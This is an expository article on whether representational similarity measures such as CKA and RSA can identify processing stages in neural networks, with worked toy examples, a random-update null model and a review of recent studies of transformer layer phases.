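# Can Representational Similarity Measures Identify Processing Stages in Neural Networks?

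## Similarity scores and the meaning of a processing stage

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer is a set of simple units, or neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Large networks have dozens of layers. Training adjusts the connections between neurons until the outputs are good, but nobody assigns each layer a job, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one does.

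Representational similarity measures are among the most common tools for identifying processing stages in neural networks. Such a measure takes the activations of two layers on the same inputs and returns a score for how similar they are. Researchers compute this score for every pair of layers in a network and often find groups of neighbouring layers that are similar to each other but different from the layers outside the group. Whether the scores justify treating each group as a processing stage depends on what they are computed from and what "stage" implies.

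### From activations to a score

A layer's representation is the matrix of its activations on n inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Two layers of the same network, given the same inputs, produce two matrices, X and Y. Each row of X corresponds to the same input as that row of Y, but the columns have no natural correspondence, and the layers may differ in width. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than thirty ways to compare representations despite this mismatch. The two most popular, CKA and RSA, avoid matching neurons by measuring how close together each layer places each pair of inputs, then comparing these measurements between layers.

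This toy example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. A small language model receives four phrases as inputs, and we record two neurons in each of two layers at the last word of each phrase.

| Input | Layer 1 (X) | Layer 2 (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| black cat | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| white cat | 1, −1 | 2, −1 |
| black dog | −1, 1 | −2, 1 |
| white dog | −1, −1 | −2, −1 |

In both layers the first neuron tracks the animal and the second the colour. Layer 2 simply doubles the animal signal.

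Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, became a standard tool for neural networks after Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for the purpose. In its usual linear form it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and each column of X and Y must have mean zero, as the toy columns already do; otherwise, its mean is subtracted first. Each entry of YᵀX takes one neuron from each layer, multiplies their activations on each input and adds up the products. The two animal neurons give 8, the two colour neurons give 4, and the mixed pairs give 0, so the numerator is 8² + 4² = 80. XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √32. YᵀY has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √272. The score is 80 / (√32 × √272),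 or about 0.86.

Comparing inputs gives the same 80 as the formula's comparison of neurons. XXᵀ is a four-by-four table of the similarity between each pair of phrases in layer 1. The entry for "black cat" and "white dog" is −2, and the corresponding entry for layer 2 is −5. Multiplying the two layers' tables entry by entry and summing the products gives the 80. The denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1.

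Representational similarity analysis, RSA, is older and comes from neuroscience. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to relate brain recordings to computational models, where the units of the model and the channels of the scanner have no correspondence at all. RSA lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each system and correlates the two lists:

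RSA(X, Y) = corr(d_X, d_Y)

Both the distance and the correlation are the researcher's choice. With squared straight-line distances, the six pairs of phrases give these values:

| Pairs of phrases | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Differ in colour only (two pairs) | 4 | 4 |
| Differ in animal only (two pairs) | 4 | 16 |
| Differ in both (two pairs) | 8 | 20 |

The six distances average 5.33 in layer 1 and 13.33 in layer 2. The products of the paired deviations from these averages sum to 53.3, and the squared deviations sum to 21.3 for layer 1 and 277.3 for layer 2. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is therefore 53.3 / √(21.3 × 277.3), or about 0.69. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, is 0.87 for the same table.

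So one pair of layers has scored 0.86, 0.69 and 0.87. The gap between CKA and RSA is partly a matter of convention. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) proves that centring RSA's distance tables can make the two measures coincide. None of these numbers means much alone. Researchers mostly use such scores to rank similarities, for example to ask whether layer 5 is more like layer 6 than like layer 12.

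### What each measure ignores

Three other measures appear often enough to need a short description.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two layers by finding the pair of weighted sums of neurons, one from each layer, that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations of all the pairs. A common variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions along which each layer's activations vary least.

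Procrustes distance measures the gap that remains between two layers' clouds of points after one is rotated or reflected to lie as close as possible to the other. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) shows that it is a true distance, so two layers close to a third cannot be far from each other.

Linear regression predicts one layer's activations from weighted sums of another's, and the score is the share of variance that the prediction explains. The score is asymmetric, since predicting layer 2 from layer 1 can work better than the reverse.

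The measures differ most in which changes to a representation leave the score unchanged. A rotation, which here includes reflections and reorderings of the neurons, moves the whole cloud of points without changing the distances between them. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. An invertible linear map replaces the activations with weighted sums of them, in a way that can be reversed, and it may stretch some directions far more than others.

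| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map | Toy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.86 |
| RSA (squared distances, Pearson) | yes | yes | no | 0.69 |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | yes | no, unless one rescales first | no | 2 (0 is a perfect match) |
| Linear regression | yes | yes | only in the predicting layer | 1 |

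The RSA row is correct for the distance used here, but a rotation can change the score under the correlation distance used in the original RSA proposal. An invertible map leaves the SVCCA score unchanged only if it also leaves the directions that SVCCA retains unchanged.

The last column shows why the choice of measure matters. Layer 2 of the toy example is layer 1 with one direction stretched, and the next layer could undo the stretch by halving a weight. If that makes the two layers equivalent, CCA and regression give the right score and CKA's score is too low. Kornblith and colleagues argue against that view because the size of each direction affects training, and networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on their large directions. They also prove that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples, and its activations are not degenerate, a measure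 that ignores every invertible linear map gives the same score whatever the layer contains. Convolutional networks for images often have layers that wide. This argument, together with CKA's better record at matching corresponding layers of separately trained networks, largely explains why most similarity maps use CKA.

### Reading a similarity map

To build a similarity map, a researcher runs one set of inputs through a network, records the activations of every layer, and computes the score for each pair of layers. The researcher then draws the scores as a heat map, with the layers in order along both axes. With CKA, the diagonal is always 1 because it compares each layer with itself, and the map is symmetric. The activations of a large network may not all fit in memory, so *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) averages the quantities used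 to compute CKA over batches of 256 inputs.

Two patterns matter most here. In the first, similarity fades smoothly with distance from the diagonal. *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* (2026) found roughly this pattern in three kinds of network that classify sprays of particles from collider experiments. Across twelve layers and three training runs of each kind, neighbouring layers were very similar, early and late layers were somewhat less so, and there was no sharp change at any single layer. In the second pattern, a run of layers are all highly similar to one another and form a bright square on the diagonal. Nguyen and colleagues saw such squares emerge in image classifiers as they made the networks wider or deeper, mostly in layers towards the output. The edges of these squares are rarely perfectly sharp, so researchers have to decide how steep a drop in similarity counts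 as a boundary.

Some of the pattern in a similarity map comes from how the network's layers are connected. In a plain network, each layer replaces the activations it receives. A residual connection carries those activations around the layer and adds the layer's output to them, so an incoming state h becomes h + g(h), where g(h) is the layer's update. Residual networks (ResNets) use these connections for images, and transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use them throughout. In a transformer, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to is called the residual stream. When Kornblith and colleagues mapped a 62-layer ResNet, they found a grid pattern because activations recorded just after an addition resembled others recorded after an addition, while those recorded inside the bypassed sections did not. The grid disappears when only the points after each addition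 are plotted. A map thus depends on where in the network researchers record activations, regardless of what function the layers serve.

### Blocks and stages

A geometric block is a run of neighbouring layers whose activations are highly similar to each other and less similar to those of layers outside the run. A functional stage is a run of layers that carries out a distinct step whose result later layers use. Calling a geometric block a functional stage therefore adds a claim about what the network does with its activations.

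Papers often treat groups of layers with similar representations as processing stages. *CAST* (2025) uses CKA to divide transformer layers into three phases and takes the clear boundaries between them as confirmation that the phases are "fundamentally different computational operations". *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) describes CKA as a way to find groups of layers that behave similarly, and to use those groups to identify changes in the network's functional role. The study of particle classifiers is more careful. It calls its maps descriptive and leaves it to other methods to determine which physical quantities the layers encode.

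A variation on the toy case shows that linear CKA can be almost 1 even when a layer adds new information. Suppose that at the word "cat" or "dog" the residual stream holds a strong animal signal, +10 or −10, and nothing about colour. The next layer copies the colour from the previous word and adds it as +1 or −1. Linear CKA between the states before and after is 400² / (400 × √(400² + 4²)), which is above 0.9999, so the two layers would look identical on a heat map. Yet without this update, a later layer that needs the colour at that position will fail unless some other layer copies it there. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) makes the general point that high similarity between two layers need not mean that they repeat the same computation.

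Finding out what a layer contributes requires intervening on it. Ablation removes a component, such as a layer, and measures the effect on the output. In a residual network, this can be done by skipping the layer and passing h on unchanged. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Stitching connects the early part of one network to the later part of another through a small trained map, and tests whether the second network can use the first one's representation. These methods have their own weaknesses. For example, skipping a layer gives the later layers an input unlike those they normally receive, which may itself cause some of the measured effect.

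These tools can make the claim that a group of layers forms a "stage" falsifiable. For example, a proposal that layers 8 to 15 of a network form a stage should pass three tests, which we can call recurrence, separation and dependence.

Recurrence means that the boundary at layer 8 should also appear with new inputs, with another reasonable measure, and in a second network trained from a different random start. The inputs have to exercise the step in question, since a stage that handles arithmetic may leave no trace on text without numbers. Nguyen and colleagues found large blocks in every training run, but the blocks' exact size and position could vary. Recurrence is weak evidence of a stage in one respect, because a grid that comes from residual connections will recur in every network with the same wiring.

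Separation means that an intervention within a stage should have a different effect from one across its boundary. If layers 10 and 11 work on the same step, swapping them should do less damage than swapping layers 7 and 8, which lie on either side of the boundary. If the damage is about the same wherever the researcher intervenes, the boundary may exist in the geometry of the representations, but it has no evident role in the computation.

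Dependence requires that later layers use the result. Kim and Lim give an exact form of this for two layers, i and a later one j, in a residual network. Layer j's update is g_j(h + g_i(h)) when layer i has acted and g_j(h) when it has not. The difference,

δ = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h),

is the part of layer j's work that exists only because of layer i. If δ is zero, the two layers sit in sequence but compute independently, however large their updates are.

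*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the middle layers of language models turn information about particular words into abstract rules, a claim about what the layers do as well as the geometry of their representations. As part of the evidence, the researchers gave a model sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share a pattern but no words, and found that CKA similarity between the two sets of representations rose in the middle layers. They then deleted one layer's contribution from the input of a chosen later layer and measured how much the later computation changed. Removing the middle-layer components that their method had singled out changed later computation more, and reduced accuracy more, than removing components elsewhere or at random. This is evidence that later computation depends on those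 components. It is weaker evidence that the middle layers form a stage with clear boundaries, because a gradual rise in importance towards the middle of the network would produce the same result, and the shape of the layer-by-layer profile changed with which parts of each layer the researchers counted.

A similarity map comes from a network running undisturbed, so of the three tests, it bears directly only on recurrence. It could still predict the results of the other two, since layers that look similar may be interchangeable and a sharp edge in the map may mark a real transition from one processing step to the next. Mathematics and experiments must establish how reliable these predictions are.

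## How similarity between layers has been read as stages

Kornblith and colleagues, the first researchers to find large blocks of similar layers, took them as a sign of wasted depth. They started with a plain convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, and made it deeper by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but the larger multiples reduced it. In the network eight times as deep, they found using CKA that more than half of the network had representations very similar to the last layer's.

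To check this, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to predict the class of each photograph. In the shallower networks, the classifiers' accuracy rose with depth. In the deepest network, it stopped rising less than halfway through, so the remaining layers added nothing that the classifiers could use.

Nguyen and colleagues then found blocks of similar layers in ResNets whose accuracy had held steady or improved as the networks grew. Whether blocks appeared depended on a network's size relative to its training data. When the researchers trained the same designs on fewer images, blocks appeared in narrower networks that had not shown them before. Inside a block, simple classifiers gained little accuracy from one layer to the next, and deleting some of the layers barely changed the network's accuracy. Similar deletions reduced accuracy more in networks without a block.

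The similarity map, the classifiers and the deletions gave consistent results, which is good evidence that such a map can predict something about function. But those results showed that the layers in a block were partly redundant, whereas a functional stage should produce something that later layers need. Layers outside the blocks also resembled their counterparts in separately trained copies of the network, while layers inside the blocks did not, which would be odd if the task required a particular stage at that point. Nguyen and colleagues traced the blocks to a single dominant principal component that the layers pass along.

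### Phases in transformers

Researchers who study transformers often interpret the same pattern the opposite way, as a sign that the layers perform the same function. The main argument for this interpretation is that models with different designs and training data repeatedly show a similar profile, in which representations change quickly near the input, stay stable in the middle layers, and change again near the output.

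Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, report three phases of similarity between adjacent layers in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B, language models with 12, 22 and 28 layers. They ran 150 short prompts through each model and measured the cosine similarity between each layer's activations and the next layer's, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In GPT-2 Small, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the network, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half, and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. They call these phases encoding, elaboration and output preparation.

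The researchers place the boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth in every model: layers 3 and 9 in GPT-2, 5 and 16 in TinyLlama, and 7 and 21 in Qwen2.5. The paper gives no procedure for finding these positions from the curves. Boundaries at fixed fractions of the depth will agree across models whatever the curves look like, so the agreement is not evidence of a universal structure. A better test would locate the steepest changes in each model separately. If these fell at very different fractions of the depth, that would count against a universal structure. The researchers describe their findings as observational and leave causal tests to later work. A caption for a different result also refers to "mock data", which is another reason to want a replication.

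*CAST* studies four models and identifies three phases, which it calls feature extraction, compression and specialisation. Its strongest evidence is separate from the similarity map. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the researchers fitted a linear map from the first layer's activations to the second's, and counted how many directions that linear map carries with substantial strength. In GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek-R1, which generate text one token at a time, the count fell sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. In RoBERTa, which reads a whole text at once, it stayed high throughout, so the test can count against a compression phase as well as for one. This supports the view that the middle layers of the text generators transform their inputs differently from the other layers, although a gradual change in the count would not justify a sharp boundary.

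Two other proposals also divide processing into stages. One has three stages, mixing, compressing and refining, and is based mainly on extreme activations. The other has four stages and is based mainly on experiments that delete layers.

### Locating the boundaries

Some researchers use similarity scores to decide where one stage ends and the next begins. Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, trained one small vision transformer and compared its neighbouring layers on 1,000 photographs. Both CKA and SVCCA were lowest between layers 4 and 5 of 12 and high from layer 6 onward. They propose that this "transition zone" separates early layers that handle low-level image information from later ones that handle more abstract information. They call this reading "speculative" and say that the measurements establish only a change in geometry.

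The agreement between CKA and SVCCA gives the proposal some support, but both were computed from the same activations from one network, and some pair of neighbouring layers always has the lowest score. A second training run with its minimum elsewhere would count against the proposal, as would a measure of abstraction that did not change at the boundary. Kapil and Upla also estimated how many dimensions each layer's representation occupies, and that number rose until it peaked at layer 8, well past the transition zone.

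Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, use the whole similarity map to find boundaries. Their transition score is the distance between two neighbouring rows of the map:

δ(ℓ) = ‖row ℓ+1 − row ℓ‖

A peak means that the layers on either side of a boundary relate differently to the rest of the network. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the peaks enclosed two large compartments in the middle. The layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looked much alike, apart from the first and last. The researchers had averaged the activations into only 32 rows before computing CKA, and such small samples can inflate the score.

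Goel and colleagues wanted to use the boundaries between compartments to improve speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and a large model checks them. The small model drafts better if it receives activations from well-chosen layers of the large one. If the compartments hold different information, using their boundaries to help choose layers should improve the drafts. The team compared this method, which used CKA, with one that used only entropy, a measure of how evenly a representation's variance is spread over different directions. In 16 comparisons across the two models, the method with CKA had a lower average number of accepted tokens in 13 and tied in the other three. The compartments might still exist, but knowing their boundaries did not help with this task.

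*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to connect similarity with function. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct the same reasoning questions in five languages. Activations for a question and its translation became more alike in the early layers, stayed alike through the middle, and diverged near the output. Activations for two different questions in the same language showed the opposite pattern. The researchers infer that the models turn language into concepts, reason with them, and turn the result back into language.

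This is stronger evidence than a block in a similarity map, because the two comparisons separate meaning from language. The exact boundaries are less certain. Shao and colleagues put the first boundary at the first inflection point of the curve for translated questions, where the second difference, g(k+1) − 2g(k) + g(k−1), changes sign. For Llama this gives layer 2. However, in the similarity values they print for one dataset, the sign changes eight times among the first ten second differences. The curve does level off early, but the rule would return a boundary for almost any slightly uneven curve.

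They also label a run of layers "idle" when the cosine similarity between neighbours exceeds 0.94, a threshold they chose after seeing that the scores levelled off at about 0.95. The output stage begins where the similarity falls below the threshold again. On three of the four datasets, no layers in Qwen2 passed the threshold, and the researchers concluded that the model had no idle phase for those tasks. The scheme is harder to refute because it allows a stage to be missing.

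Their fine-tuning experiments are a more direct test. On ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, training only Llama's active reasoning layers gave 57.7% accuracy, compared with 37.3% to 48.1% for the other regions. But that region had 18 layers and the others had two, ten and two, so its size may explain the advantage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training the first two layers gave 74.0%, compared with 67.9% for the 20 active reasoning layers and 56.5% for the last two, which size cannot explain. Early layers evidently matter for adapting this model to these problems. To show that a stage ends at layer 2, the researchers would also have to move the boundary, for example by training layers 1 to 4, and find that the advantage shrank.

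Choosing boundaries before the main experiment removes some of this freedom. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) does this in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The paper studies a method for reading concepts such as "black hole" from a model's activations, and applies it in a "workspace band" of middle layers located with a CKA block and other diagnostics. Its version of CKA compares layers by the directions they associate with words in the vocabulary, rather than by their activations on a set of inputs.

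The best version of the method ranked the right concept among its top ten in 54.5% of tests, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method. Replacing one concept's representation with another's also shifted the models' answers in the predicted direction, which is causal evidence that the representations influence those answers. However, the ranking test counts a success at any layer in the band, so it doesn't show whether an equally wide band a few layers earlier or later would do as well. If it did, the band would still be a useful place to look, but its edges would have no special meaning.

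### A network with no stages

A null model shows how much of this evidence could arise without any stages. Suppose each layer adds an independent random update of the same size to the residual stream, and there are many more inputs than neurons. Let U₁, U₂, … be the updates, and let Xₐ be the sum of the first a of them. Each update has the same variance in every direction, so UᵢᵀUᵢ is approximately cI, where c is a constant and I is the identity matrix. Different updates are uncorrelated, so UᵢᵀUⱼ is approximately zero when i ≠ j.

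Now take a later state, X_b, which is the sum of the first b updates. The two states have only the first a updates in common, which gives

XₐᵀXₐ ≈ acI

X_bᵀX_b ≈ bcI

X_bᵀXₐ ≈ acI

Putting these into the formula for CKA gives

CKA(Xₐ, X_b) ≈ ‖acI‖² / (‖acI‖ · ‖bcI‖) = a/b

States 1 and 2 therefore score 0.50, states 10 and 11 score 0.91, and states 20 and 24 score 0.83. Each update is the same size but is added to a larger sum, so neighbouring states become more similar with depth. On a heat map this looks like rapid early change followed by a large late block, even though every layer does the same meaningless thing. The growth that produces this pattern also occurs in real transformers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that residual stream activations grow larger on average from layer to layer.

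*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* also found that neighbouring layers were more alike in larger models.

The usual methods for finding boundaries will divide this structureless network too. A clustering method set to find three groups will return three, and if it makes the least similar pair in each group as similar as possible, it divides 24 random-update layers into 1–2, 3–8 and 9–24. These groups could be mistaken for a short input phase, a middle phase and a long output phase. Goel and colleagues' transition score would be 0.92 at the first boundary, 0.26 halfway through and 0.13 at the last, so a peak near the input can occur without stages. The cosine similarity between neighbouring states is √(a/b), which exceeds Shao and colleagues' threshold for idle layers from layer 8 onward.

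Unequal updates can produce a dip in similarity in the middle of a network or near its output, which equal updates cannot. When the updates differ in size, a and b in the formula become sums of the squared sizes. If layer 5's update is twice as large as the others, CKA is 0.75 between states 3 and 4, 0.50 between states 4 and 5, and 0.89 between states 5 and 6. This dip resembles the transition zone in *TGO-II*, even though layer 5's update is as random as the others.

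The published comparisons differ in how well they exclude this explanation:

| Comparison | Result | Does it exclude random updates? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network (Pandey and colleagues) | Cosine similarity is above 0.92 at every layer | No. Training changes the profile, but random updates with the trained network's sizes could still produce it |
| Layers in shuffled order (Pandey and colleagues) | The reported patterns disappear | No. Shuffling would also disrupt a sum of random updates |
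| Translated questions and different questions (Shao and colleagues) | The two similarity curves move in opposite directions | Yes for the overall pattern, but not for the exact boundaries |
| Sequences with the same pattern but different words (Zhang and colleagues) | CKA rises in the middle layers | Yes for the rise, but not for sharp boundaries |

The last two comparisons are more informative because they compare different inputs at the same layer. Independent random updates would make a question and its translation less alike with depth, not more. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of an internal region using CKA, classifiers for abstract rules and estimates of dimensionality, but the layer-by-layer curves did not match in every model, so the region's edges remain uncertain.

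*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) uses a different kind of control. It measures how often two layers from different models agree on an input's ten nearest neighbours among 2,048 inputs, and finds far more agreement than if the neighbours were chosen at random. This control does not model a running sum. The agreement between models is still evidence against purely random updates, because those would be unrelated in two separate networks. But a gradual change shared by all the models would explain the result just as well as a shared set of stages would.

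Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compare 16 language models with a sum of uncorrelated updates. Their measure, effective depth, equals 1 divided by the average score in the similarity map. For L layers with uncorrelated updates of equal size, the average is (L + 1)/(2L), so the effective depth is 2L/(L + 1), which is less than 2 for a network of any depth. A low effective depth is therefore not evidence that most layers are idle.

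Fifteen of the 16 models fell 20% to 44% below this reference value, so their layers were more alike than the null model implies. In a 32-layer model, for example, a 40% gap means an average CKA of about 0.86 instead of 0.52. The exception, Gemma-3-12b, also fell below the reference once the researchers corrected for unusually large activations. The gap remained after they accounted for the measured sizes of the updates and for the initial state, but accounting for the measured similarity between updates more than closed it. This suggests that real layers tend to add related updates rather than independent ones.

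Trained transformers therefore do not behave exactly like the null model, but the difference is not evidence of stages, because effective depth is an average over the whole map. A network that changes smoothly can have the same average as one with three sharp blocks. To test a proposed boundary, researchers would need to compare the network with a reference model whose updates have the same measured sizes and correlations, and check whether similarity drops more at that boundary than the reference predicts. None of the phase studies described here reports that comparison.

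## What the mathematics lets a similarity score show

Even when random updates cannot explain a drop in similarity or a run of high scores, the interpretation of the pattern still depends on how strongly different changes in a layer affect the score. For CKA, these effects can be calculated exactly from the formula.

### Large components dominate the score

A layer's principal components are the directions along which its activations vary, ranked by how much of the variance each one carries. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite linear CKA in terms of these components:

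CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance of layer X's i-th component, and uᵢ lists the position of every input along that component, scaled to length 1. μⱼ and vⱼ are the same quantities for layer Y. The term ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is 1 if the two components arrange the inputs in the same way, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. CKA compares every component of one layer with every component of the other, and weights each comparison by the product of the two variances.

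Suppose two layers share a first component with a variance of 90, and each also has two smaller components with a variance of 5 that are unrelated to the other layer's. Only the shared component contributes to the numerator of CKA, which is 90 × 90 = 8,100. The denominator is the product of two square roots, each √(8,100 + 25 + 25), so it is 8,150 and CKA is 0.994. A tenth of each layer's variance is unrelated to the other layer, but this lowers the score by only 0.006. Linear regression would give 0.90, and the average squared correlation from CCA would be 0.33.

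CKA falls even less when the variance that changes is spread across many small components. If the common component carries half the variance and 50 small components divide the rest equally, replacing all 50 still leaves CKA at 0.25 / 0.255, or about 0.98.

A similarity score can miss changes in small components that a network needs for its task. In a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, the large component might encode the brightness of a photograph and the small ones the shape of the ears and muzzle. A later layer can use a small component by giving it a large weight. If the next layer's small components no longer encode the shapes, the network can no longer distinguish the animals, yet a similarity map would show two almost identical layers.

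Separately trained networks tend to agree on their large components, which gives some reason to weight those components more. Kornblith and colleagues found about ten shared dimensions in the last hidden layer of two image classifiers trained on a ten-class task, so the large components there probably encoded the class. It is harder to know which components matter in the middle of a network.

If one principal component carries nearly all the variance in each layer, the others hardly affect the CKA score. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) point out in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* that CKA then becomes the squared cosine similarity between the two layers' first principal components. In a map of CKA scores between such layers, a block of high scores means that many layers have the same first component, but it reveals almost nothing about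 the rest of their activations.

### Moving a group of inputs

CKA can also fall when nothing that the network uses has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove this for an operation they call subset translation. Take a centred representation X, leave a subset S of the inputs in place, and move all the others a distance c in a single direction v. As c grows, CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

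ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) × √D

The first term depends on ρ, the share of inputs that stay in place. This term is 1 when half of them stay and close to 0 when very few do. The second term measures how far the centre of S lies from the centre of all the inputs, relative to the usual size of the activations. D is the effective dimension, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². It is 1 if one component carries all the variance, and equals the number of components if they all carry the same amount.

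The proof examines the altered copy as c grows. Centring the copy gives the inputs in S an offset of −c(1 − ρ) along v and the others an offset of +cρ. These offsets eventually become much larger than every other difference between the inputs, so the copy effectively has a single component, which distinguishes only the two groups. CKA then depends on how well the original representation separates the same groups. The numerator comes from the squared distance between the group means, which depends only on ρ and the mean of S because X is centred. The denominator contains √Σλᵢ², which equals the average squared norm divided by √D. Combining these terms gives the formula.

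For example, suppose that a tenth of the inputs stay fixed, the squared norm of their mean is 0.2 of the average squared norm, and the effective dimension is 25. CKA then falls towards (0.1/0.9) × 0.2 × 5, or 0.11. The shift does not have to be enormous. If v is a direction in which X does not vary, the same quantities determine the score at every distance:

| Shift, relative to the typical norm of an activation | CKA with the original |
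|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| Limit | 0.11 |

The shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to v. Davari and colleagues also prove that if a flat boundary separates the two groups, one can choose v so that the same boundary separates them by the same margin after the shift. A linear classifier would then work equally well on both versions. Most transformers, however, rescale the residual stream before each layer, so a very large shift would shrink the other signals, and later weights would have to compensate.

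A single outlier can have the same effect. With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 25, moving one input of average norm far enough from the rest lowers CKA to about 0.0005. Such outliers occur naturally in trained networks. Davari and colleagues also deliberately changed similarity maps with little effect on the networks' outputs.

### Why agreement with RSA adds little

Agreement between CKA and RSA can look like independent confirmation, but Williams shows that the two are almost the same calculation. If K = XXᵀ is the table of similarities between inputs that CKA uses, the squared distance between inputs i and j is

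Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

Centring a table means subtracting the mean of each row and each column, then adding back the overall mean. Kᵢᵢ is constant along each row and Kⱼⱼ is constant down each column, so centring removes both. This leaves −2 times the centred K. The factor of −2 appears for both layers and cancels when we compare their tables by cosine similarity, so RSA with this centring step is identical to linear CKA.

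The toy example of black and white cats and dogs confirms this. The squared distances from "black cat" to the four phrases, including itself, are 0, 4, 4 and 8 in layer 1 and 0, 4, 16 and 20 in layer 2. After centring, they become −4, 0, 0 and 4 in layer 1 and −10, −6, 6 and 10 in layer 2. Across all four rows, the cosine similarity between the centred tables is 0.86, the same as CKA. The earlier RSA score was 0.69 because the calculation left out the zero distance between each phrase and itself.

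Finding the same boundary with both linear CKA and this kind of RSA is therefore weak corroboration. Both measures give large components more weight and are sensitive to shifted inputs. Leaving out the centring step does not make RSA a better check. Williams gives an example with three inputs for which CKA is 0 but uncentred RSA is about 1/3, the lowest score that three points in a plane can produce. The proof does not cover RSA with rank correlations, so agreement with that version is somewhat more informative.

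### Different representations for the same function

Networks can compute the same function with very different representations, so a better similarity measure would not remove every difficulty. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses this exactly for networks with two linear layers. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden state h = W₁x, and the second turns h into the output W₂h. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the hidden state becomes Qh but the output stays the same, because Q⁻¹Q is the identity.

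The theorem describes every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task as well as possible. Some of these solutions differ by more than a choice of Q. For example, the first layer may pass on parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, and the second layer then cancels them.

Most of these solutions place few constraints on the hidden layer. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a task about items in a hierarchy, finding optimal weights for which the hidden states formed the shape of an elephant. When they varied two networks' weights at random among solutions, RSA scores between the hidden layers fluctuated unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function throughout. Linear regression could mislead in the other direction, sometimes predicting one hidden layer well from another when the networks computed different functions.

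If a solution minimises either the total squared weights or the sum of the squared hidden activations and squared output weights, the training data completely determine its table of similarities between inputs, so RSA comparisons are stable. However, the two kinds of solution can compute the same function with different tables, so even here a lower score does not imply a different function.

Braun and colleagues asked why real networks might tend towards such solutions. Robustness to random errors in the weights favours them, specifically those with small hidden activations and output weights. Good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not require such solutions. Training methods often favour small weights too, so representation and function may be more closely linked in practice than the full set of solutions suggests.

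To see whether nonlinear networks have similar freedom, they trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted class for any training image. This shows that the freedom exists, though ordinary training may use little of it.

Harder tasks may also leave networks with less freedom. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider pairs of networks with no more neurons than a sufficiently hard task requires. They prove that if weighted sums plus a constant can convert one network's activations into the other's at two neighbouring layers, individual neurons must match as well. They also prove that a match of this kind at the final layer extends back through the earlier layers.

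These results make it more plausible that separately trained networks share representations for a reason. They do not guarantee a high CKA score, because matched neurons in networks with the ReLU activation function can still differ in scale. They also compare corresponding layers of two networks, so they do not locate the boundary between stages within one network. Networks with large blocks of redundant layers, such as those Nguyen and colleagues studied, are unlikely to be minimal.

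### States and the operations between them

A similarity score compares states (the activations at two points in a network), whereas a stage is defined by the operations on those states. A layer can compute something new from information already in the state and leave that state almost unchanged, as the layer that copied a colour did in the earlier toy example.

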